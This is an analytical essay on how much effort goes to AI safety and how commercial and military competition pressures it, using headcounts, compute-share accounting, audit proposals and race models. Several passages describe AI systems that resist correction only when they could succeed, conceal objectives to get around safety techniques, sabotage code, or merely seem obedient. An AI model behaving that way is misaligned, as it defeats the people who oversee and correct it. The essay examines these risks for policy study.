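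People who knew particular organisations found some counts too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley estimated that it had 18 technical safety staff, where the list had 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The Berkeley researcher thought the total was too low. Some staff at the listed organisations don't work on safety, but the lists leave out many Chinese groups and the academics who work on safety without calling it that.

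It is harder still to say how many of the 1,100 work on loss of control. The technical list includes people who study misuse and "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Only two organisations, with 11 people between them, are labelled "AI control", meaning research on safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned. The full total is much higher than 11, because interpretability research and tests for dangerous behaviour are also relevant to the problem. This matters for the argument about neglect because 80,000 Hours suggests that returns to extra effort may increase while a field has fewer than about 100 people. AI safety as a whole is past that threshold, but some of the specialities closest to loss of control may not be.

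The author found that the number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 750 technical researchers by September 2026. The author's earlier model was too low, predicting 484 for 2025 when the new lists showed 620.

Headcounts may also matter less as AI takes over more of the work. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index, which Claude models scored. AI has also taken over more of the monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. If AI can do much of the research on loss of control, a small team with many chips could do more of it than a large team with few, and compute would be a better measure of effort than headcount.

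### What the companies publish

Outsiders can also measure effort by looking at what researchers publish. A study of publications up to 2025 collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's publications over time.

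OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's had risen slightly, and Anthropic's had clearly fallen. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dated from around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it equal to OpenAI.

That conclusion is shaky. Readers pointed out that the study left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, and one reader listed 15 missing items. If, for example, half of the 86 Anthropic posts in the study were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50% to 57%. The blog is fairly new, so the missing items fall mostly in the later years, and including them would flatten or even reverse the decline. The comparison with Google DeepMind is also flawed, because DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to frontier models,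 and a paper in an index is a much smaller event than a post on a company's front page. Even without these problems, the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Publication counts also have a bias that better data collection wouldn't remove. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model has good reason to keep it secret, while a safety paper helps its reputation and reveals few trade secrets. Published work will therefore tend to overstate the share of effort that goes to safety, especially at more secretive companies. A company could appear more committed to safety by publishing less of its other research.

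### Money from outside the companies

Charitable donors fund much of the safety work outside the developers, alongside government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. For years most of the charitable money came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to give out about $40 million over five months. That was a big programme for the field, but about a tenth of the rough estimate above for the cost of the compute Anthropic's safety research used in a single quarter.

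Safety money spent by developers buys different things from money given to outside groups. Most of a grant to a university group may go on salaries, and it can pay for research that a developer doesn't want to fund, including criticism of the developer. But outsiders usually can't study a company's unreleased models, however much money they have.

The wealth of AI companies is changing the scale of giving. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held shares then worth about $130 billion, and it committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth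 billions more.

Little of this money may reach research on loss of control. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on children, and the Anthropic founders' pledge doesn't commit them to any particular cause. But if even 2% of the $25 billion went to control-related safety research, it would receive $500 million, more than twelve times the 2025 programme. If returns are logarithmic, this work could then stop being neglected at the margin within a few years, even if it still had less money than the risk warrants.

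That depends on whether good researchers and projects appear as fast as the money does. Another worry is that grantees may not be independent. These fortunes consist largely of shares in frontier developers, so a grantee who argues for slower development could make the donor poorer by succeeding. Much less of the wealth of Coefficient Giving's main donors depends on how fast AI develops.

### How one project changes the share

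Many projects make AI both safer and more capable. Training models on human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, was partly a response to the difficulty of writing down what people want from an AI system. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. It isn't obvious whether a company should count such work as safety research, and the choice can change its safety spending figure more than any change in how it uses its chips.

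A hypothetical developer has 1,000 units of compute for R&D. It uses 60 for projects that only improve safety and 100 to train a model that finds mistakes in other models' work. The safety team uses this model to catch sabotage in code, and the product team uses its verdicts to train another model to write better code. The remaining 840 units go to capability research.

| How the developer counts the mistake-finding model | Safety's share of R&D compute |
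|---|---|
| As capability research | 6% |
| Half as each | 11% |
| As safety research | 16% |

The share nearly triples between the first row and the last, although the developer uses its chips in the same way in both. Other ways of counting can lower it. If half of the 60 units go to stopping people from misusing models to build weapons, only 3% of R&D compute is clearly aimed at loss of control. If the developer uses another 1,000 units to serve customers, safety falls from 6% of R&D compute to 3% of all compute.

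Anthropic's 6% follows the strict rule in the first row, at least for work that serves both purposes. A rival doing exactly the same work could report 16% under the loosest rule. Even 16% is only about half of the third that Bengio and others have called for, though their figure is a share of budgets rather than compute and covers ethical use as well as safety.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that developers would find harder to exploit. Limiting the activities it covers should slow progress even if companies relabel their work, and experts should be able to apply it without much disagreement. They reject counting everything a company does as capabilities, which would meet these criteria, partly because it would leave the company no compute for safety. Instead, they would count doubtful cases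 as capabilities, since misclassifying a harmless project does less damage than missing a capabilities project, and they worry little about work that uses hardly any compute.

That is sensible for pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is built. When used to measure neglect, it biases the safety share downward, so the result is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. It may still be the better number to publish, because a company under pressure to look responsible will otherwise be tempted to choose the last row of the table.

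### Audited disclosures

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, wants companies to publish such figures regularly and have outsiders check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, presents this as a first step towards pacing. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal limits some input to AI research, and that a company could evade any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule that delays internal deployment, a developer's use of its own new model inside the company, would need someone to check what all the company's chips are running.

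*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure. A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording among other things who started it, when it ran and on what kind of chip. Next it would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how many chips stood idle, and use both AI and human judgement to sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities. Any job that improved capabilities would count as capabilities, even if it also helped safety. The mistake-finding model would therefore go in the first row of the table.

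The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. This is a fairly strong check on large-scale relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The check works only if the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise a capability project.

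Dean and Larsen use invented percentages to show what a disclosure would look like. Without pacing, 64% of compute goes to capability R&D, 4% to non-capability R&D, 21% to serving customers (including 2 points whose output feeds back into training), and 4% to safeguard classifiers, while 7% sits idle. With pacing, capabilities get 20% (down from 66%, if those 2 points count as capabilities) and customers get 51%. Non-capability work makes up about 6% of R&D compute in the example without pacing. This matches Anthropic's estimate but isn't evidence for it, because the percentages are invented.

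An outside auditor would have to verify that the chips it can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. The second claim could be hard to verify. In Lifland's example, a company might have models on its public service do AI research and then bring the results back in, so that the research looks like sales. As Gan notes, cloud providers can already tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

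Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic procedure, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then by taking extra measures. If that means 6% of total compute, the audits could show whether capability research had fallen from 66% to 20%, but not whether a company had doubled its safety research from 4% to 8%. They would therefore be much better at verifying a slowdown than at determining whether a developer neglects safety.

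They would also ask companies to reveal information their competitors want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. Anthropic let METR closely examine how much AI was speeding up its research and freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A biweekly account of where every chip went would raise the same objection, and if only one company published such an account, it would help rivals that published nothing.

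## How competition for revenue can crowd out caution

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors. Competition could also affect safety more directly, by leading a developer to spend less time and money on safety than it would without competitors. One reason to expect this is that the developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Another is that if it slows down to avoid one, a rival may take its customers.

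### Who would pay for a catastrophe

Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for three more months. Releasing it now brings in an extra profit, G, but raises the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. A company that cares only about money releases the model if

G > Δp × L

where L is what the company itself would lose. For everyone else, the loss that matters is the total damage, which may be far larger. L can't exceed what the company owns, because courts can't collect damages from a company with nothing left.

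Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. At $10 million a life, the value Jones uses, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, about 2,300 times the company's value. If early release earned such a company $10 billion but added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that destroyed the company and killed every American, the company's expected loss would be $1.5 billion. It would therefore go ahead, even though the expected loss to Americans would be $3.4 trillion. The company would wait only if the added risk exceeded about 1 in 150, while an agency that counted every American life would want it to wait if the added risk exceeded about 1 in 340,000.

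This ignores that the company's owners and staff would die too. But if 10,000 of them valued their own lives at $10 million each, that would add only $100 billion to L.

Customers also gain from early release. Allowing for this, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a monopolist releases at the right time only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by its own liability, equals the benefit to customers divided by its own profit. In the example, the ratio for harm is about 2,300, so the timing would be right only if early release were worth some $23 trillion to customers, or about three quarters of a year's American GDP. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay in full for a $100 billion disaster. If the law made it do so, it would bear all of the harm and keep only part of the benefit, so by the same condition it would be too cautious. Limited liability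 therefore matters most for the largest disasters, which include a strict loss of control.

Insurance might encourage caution, because an insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would charge reckless companies more. But Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares, warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. That is weak evidence of indifference, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors. Still, it does mean that going public did not make Anthropic pay for harm to outsiders.

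### A race between two teams

A race can be dangerous even if the companies would lose everything in a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

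Suppose two teams compete with μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut precautions, and both have reason to keep cutting until s = 0.5. At that point, the added risk of disaster from a further cut would cancel out the gain from winning more often.

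Each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were careful. But the chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. For n teams, the safety level is μ / (e × n), capped at 1.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and some variations.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
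|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

*Probability of disaster*

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in this example, while lower enmity between them makes it safer. Larger differences in capability (a higher μ) also make it safer, because skimping on safety is then less likely to change who wins. The race is more dangerous when teams have information about capabilities than when they have none, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners.

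There are exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, five teams are safer than two, with a risk of 0.5% instead of 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

For companies, enmity could be read as the fraction of success's value that a developer loses if a rival succeeds first. It would be near 1 for a company that could repay its debts only by leading the market, and near 0 for one that could sell the second-best model for almost as much as the best.

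The model makes some strong assumptions. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit and adds nothing to what the AI can do or what customers will pay for it. One team takes the whole prize, and only that team can cause a disaster. The teams also choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, whereas AI companies release new AI systems every few months and watch their rivals closely.

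### Whether greater danger would slow the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also concludes that more competitors make the race riskier. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as more of them enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

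In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of companies is above the critical number, it also makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. With fewer companies, it makes catastrophe less likely, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in a market with few developers, but nobody knows what the critical number is for the real market.

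Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the danger doesn't deter companies racing to deploy AI. In a simplified version of the argument, a rival is certain to deploy a dangerous AI if a company doesn't. If V is the prize for going first, p the probability of catastrophe and D what each company would lose in one, then going first is worth V − pD and waiting is worth −pD. Going first is therefore better by V, however large D is. Tan concludes that smaller disasters wouldn't work as warnings either, because the winner would still take the whole prize.

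Tan proposes either making the company that deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D, the loss to both racers, or having the winner share the prize. Liability of that size would soon exceed what a company owns, and after an extinction nobody could be sued. Tan replies that a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability for survivable failures also discourages unsurvivable ones. This is reasonable if misaligned systems usually fail in small ways first, but not if they behave well until they are capable enough to take over.

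The catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison only because the rival will deploy anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the more capable company's AI is ahead of that research. A leader that pauses therefore lowers the risk for both companies. When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves. When the danger is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

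This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that companies might slow down out of self-interest. But the danger may have to be very high before they do. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race, and by 5% if both keep to the speed of safety research. In this model, the slower speed makes them better off only if the chance of disaster from racing is more than about 5% a year. An agency that counted lives would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

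Information has a different effect here than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about the models companies have in-house. They assume that companies can respond to what they learn, which seems closer to how the industry works, so the case for the compute disclosures described earlier still holds despite the older model's finding that more information can increase risk.

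Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for the market from the effect of each developer counting only a third of the danger from its own research. Three developers race through the same 18-month period as in Gan's other model, with the same 75% probability of catastrophe. The rule that would maximise their combined payoff, even ignoring losses to the public, would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. If speed no longer affected who won the market, but developers still counted only a third of the danger, the probability would be 12%. If they counted all of the danger but still competed for the market, it would be 33%.

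The contest thus accounts for 39% to 91% of the gap between racing and coordination, depending on which cause Gan removes first, with an average of 65%. The average falls to 44% if the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Each cause makes the other worse, so a policy that dealt with only liability or only competition would leave a lot of risk. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would put half of their compute into capability research, so these figures can't show that competition drives real companies.

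Competition can also delay a release. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a company may hold back so that a rival's customers discover the faults first, which is useful when the two companies build their AI in similar ways. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to releasing too late, and eventually to waiting as long as they would if they cooperated. But the model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period without further harm. That may be true of a faulty chatbot, but not of an AI that people have lost control of.

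There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave participants a repeated choice between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk. This result fits Tan's model better than Fudenberg and Koh's. The experiment is weak evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and months to decide.

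### Anthropic's revenue and spending commitments

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much a delay might cost. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-on-quarter growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of commercial pressure, because most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

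If revenue grew by another 47% in the following quarter, it would reach $25 billion. A three-month standstill would therefore cost Anthropic about $8 billion in revenue, though less in profit. The $10 billion in the earlier example is high for three months, but not absurd.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, and expects to incur $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. Ortutay puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year, so without growth Anthropic couldn't pay for its computing from sales, let alone its staff. Customers mostly pay for what they use, and much of the revenue isn't under long-term contract, so they could quickly move to a better model while Anthropic still owed money for its chips.

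Anthropic has enough cash to wait three months, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion before the share sale. The sale raised $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. That gave Anthropic about $210 billion in total, roughly three times its computing bill for the next year. But Ortutay expects Anthropic to run through its money quickly unless it can keep raising more. If so, the pressure not to wait comes from the need to convince future investors that the company will still be among the leaders in several years.

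Anthropic's prospectus supports the idea that a company loses more by being cautious when it has rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow its capability research only if the rest of the industry does too. Companies have a legal reason to exaggerate threats in a prospectus, since investors can sue over risks that it leaves out. Even so, these statements are close to what a company in one of the race models would say.

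*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over the next five years. A return of 10% a year on that amount would be $700 billion, about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mills argues that developers will have to outpace one another to earn such profits. Companies could still decide to build less than forecast, but that becomes harder as they borrow more and sign more contracts.

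### How much power investors have

Outside shareholders mostly can't dismiss Anthropic's managers for slowing down, a power that would make commercial pressure very hard to resist. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can't directly own its stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

This arrangement protects the founders' judgement more than it protects safety. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. No outside investor could stop the founders from giving up revenue for the sake of caution, but the founders could also decide not to. Before the prospectus came out, Fortune (2026) reported that the trust's position was less secure than it seemed, because a supermajority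 of investors could terminate the arrangement.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the company that sells ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. On paper this is a stronger protection than Anthropic's, because it specifies what directors must prioritize. It hasn't yet been tested under public shareholders, since OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public before 2027. One observer told Fortune that it wouldn't be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to get a good price.

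Neither structure removes the pressure to grow. A company that needs to raise money has to please even investors who have no votes, because they can refuse to buy shares. Employees paid partly in shares also lose money if the company falls behind. Anthropic's founders have chosen a strategy that depends on investors' continued enthusiasm, though its shareholders do not force it to race.

### Less time for testing

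The clearest reported cases of a developer sacrificing caution to save time involve OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. It had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

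In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Some testers of the o3 model had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released two years earlier. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that the change was due to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

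OpenAI's reply is partly convincing, because an automated test can do in hours what once took people weeks. But one tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some faults appear only after people have worked with a model long enough to think of the right question, and a faster computer doesn't help much with that. It is also unclear how far these reports apply today, because they concern one company, come mostly from anonymous sources and are well over a year old.

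A week saved on testing is worth more to a company when its rivals release models often. In Gan's model, a year's head start over two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the market from 33% to 55%. If the benefit is roughly proportional to the length of the lead, a week would add about 0.4 percentage points, worth about $4 billion in a trillion-dollar market. A safety team asking for another week would have to persuade managers that the extra testing was worth more than that to the company.

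### Slowing down together

By September 2026, the heads of several rival companies were publicly saying they wanted to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called for pacing, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on tools for pacing. The companies' support doesn't prove that they put safety before profit, since Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may support common rules to relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals.

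A developer that slows down alone may not reduce the risk much. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of three developers cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all of them, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, find that a convincing commitment by one developer leads others to slow down too. Both models imply that the developer needs a way to prove it has kept its word.

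If all three promise to slow down, each can still gain by secretly speeding up. The audits of compute described earlier might catch large violations. In Gan's model, a rule that only required companies to do more safety research would be less useful, because racing developers respond by putting more compute into capability research too. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% at every developer reduces the model's probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 does not limit the speed of development.

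US antitrust law makes it legally risky for AI companies to agree on a pace of development. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. An agreement to delay better models could look like such a restriction, whatever the motive. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would allow companies to discuss safety, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

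The suit is only an accusation, and it may fail. US law lets a company decide on its own to slow down, even if it does so because it expects its rivals to do the same. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves this way, by only watching and responding to each other. But real companies would want to discuss what counts as dangerous, how long to wait and how to check, and each discussion would give a plaintiff more evidence of an agreement.

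AI companies face less antitrust risk when they agree on safety standards than when they agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Gan notes that under a US law on cooperative research, the Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. But a law firm that Gan cites warned that the regular meetings on standards planned under the White House accord might raise antitrust concerns.

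Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is good reason to be wary of an exemption, because a few large companies that could lawfully agree to delay new products might also use the agreement to keep prices high and newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Guidance that let companies share safety findings and test methods, but not discuss prices, would avoid much of this danger. But it would not settle the most contentious question, which is whether companies may agree to pace themselves by selling products later than they otherwise could.

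One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, to set minimum standards and police each other. If members shared the cost of any member's accident, each would have a financial reason to inspect the others. This could work for accidents the members could afford, but not for the catastrophes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the insurance industry may be unable to cover.

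A government could also impose the same limit on every company by law, so companies wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals. But developers in other countries could still continue, and governments are very worried about falling behind them.

### What customers will pay for

Not all caution costs a developer money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email, code and bank accounts needs the agent to follow instructions, and will pay more for one that does.

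An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a model that goes rogue could cost its developer money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and loss of trust among business customers. The analyst treats this as an ordinary operational risk that grows as agents gain more autonomy. A company that sells agents therefore has good reason to work on control.

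In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose instead that teams regain half of that speed because safer systems win customers, who bring in money for research. This is equivalent to doubling μ from 1 to 2. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster falls from 50% to zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and from 67% to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. If teams regained all of the lost speed, they would have no reason to skimp on safety.

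This helps explain why developers spend as much as they do on making models follow instructions, resist malicious ones and stay within the permissions users give them. These are real control problems, and work on them may also help with more capable systems, for instance if better monitoring of coding agents catches sabotage as well as mistakes. Counting only specialised safety teams misses this work and so overstates how neglected the problem is.

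However, customers can reward only what they can see. Suppose a fault makes an agent wipe a database once in every 10,000 tasks. If customers set a million tasks a day, they will report 100 wiped databases daily, and the developer will fix the fault quickly. But suppose a different fault makes the system resist correction only when it has a real chance of succeeding. Customers will report nothing, perhaps for years, and a rival that ignores the problem will have equally satisfied customers and more money to spend on capability research.

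Market pressure may make such faults harder to find. A developer that trains a model on customers' approval rewards it for seeming obedient, and the experiment described earlier showed that feedback can make a system more convincing without making it more accurate. A customer who tries out a chatbot for a week can't tell whether it only seems obedient, and developers can find this hard to measure too. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

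Some risks also arise before anyone buys the product. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could introduce vulnerabilities into future models or lead to models operating outside its controls. Customers would have no chance to object by switching to a competitor. Sabotaged code is bad for business, so the company has its own reasons to prevent it, but every extra check slows down work that the models appear to be speeding up.

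Commercial incentives favor gradual disempowerment. A customer who has forgotten how to do a job without AI is less likely to cancel a subscription, and a ministry that can't function without its AI system will keep paying for it. A developer could make such systems perfectly obedient and still profit from people's growing dependence on them, so demand for obedient products does nothing to slow this route to losing control.

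## How the pursuit of military advantage weighs on safety

A government can order every developer in its country to slow down, so that none loses ground to the others. But it may fear that a foreign rival will turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours see a threat and arm as well, and all of them end up less safe.

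### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell whether others are preparing to attack or to defend themselves.

Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same model to look for flaws in a power grid's software. A foreign intelligence service that sees only a data centre full of chips can't know which use the owner intends, and will probably assume the worse one.

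Suppose a government believes that racing would raise the chance of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points, and that domination by a rival would be half as bad as losing control. It will race if it thinks slowing down would raise the chance of domination by more than 10 points. If it sees a 50% chance that the rival will promise to slow down, secretly keep going and become dominant, slowing down looks much worse than racing. The rival can reason the same way, so both may race even though neither wants to dominate the other. But if inspectors would catch nine out of ten such violations in time for the government to respond, the added risk of domination falls to 5 points, and slowing down becomes the better choice.

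The blogger josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and surveys ways each side could check on the other. The compute audits described earlier depend on companies opening their records. A military laboratory would be much less willing to open its records to a foreign inspector.

Most of what companies can lose to each other can be measured in money. But a government may believe that coming second would end its country's independence, and no payment would make up for that. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this belief counts as high enmity, which makes disaster more likely. However, a government has more reason than a company to fear an accident, because its own citizens would be among the dead. Some of the externality remains even for the United States government, since about 24 in every 25 people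 live in other countries.

Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If an AI agent wipes a business's database, the business complains to the developer, which can then fix the fault. But Anthropic can't see what the US military asks its Claude models to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitor on the national security version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. Anthropic may therefore never learn of a failure unless the Pentagon reports it.

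### The Pentagon's strategy

The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued an AI strategy on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

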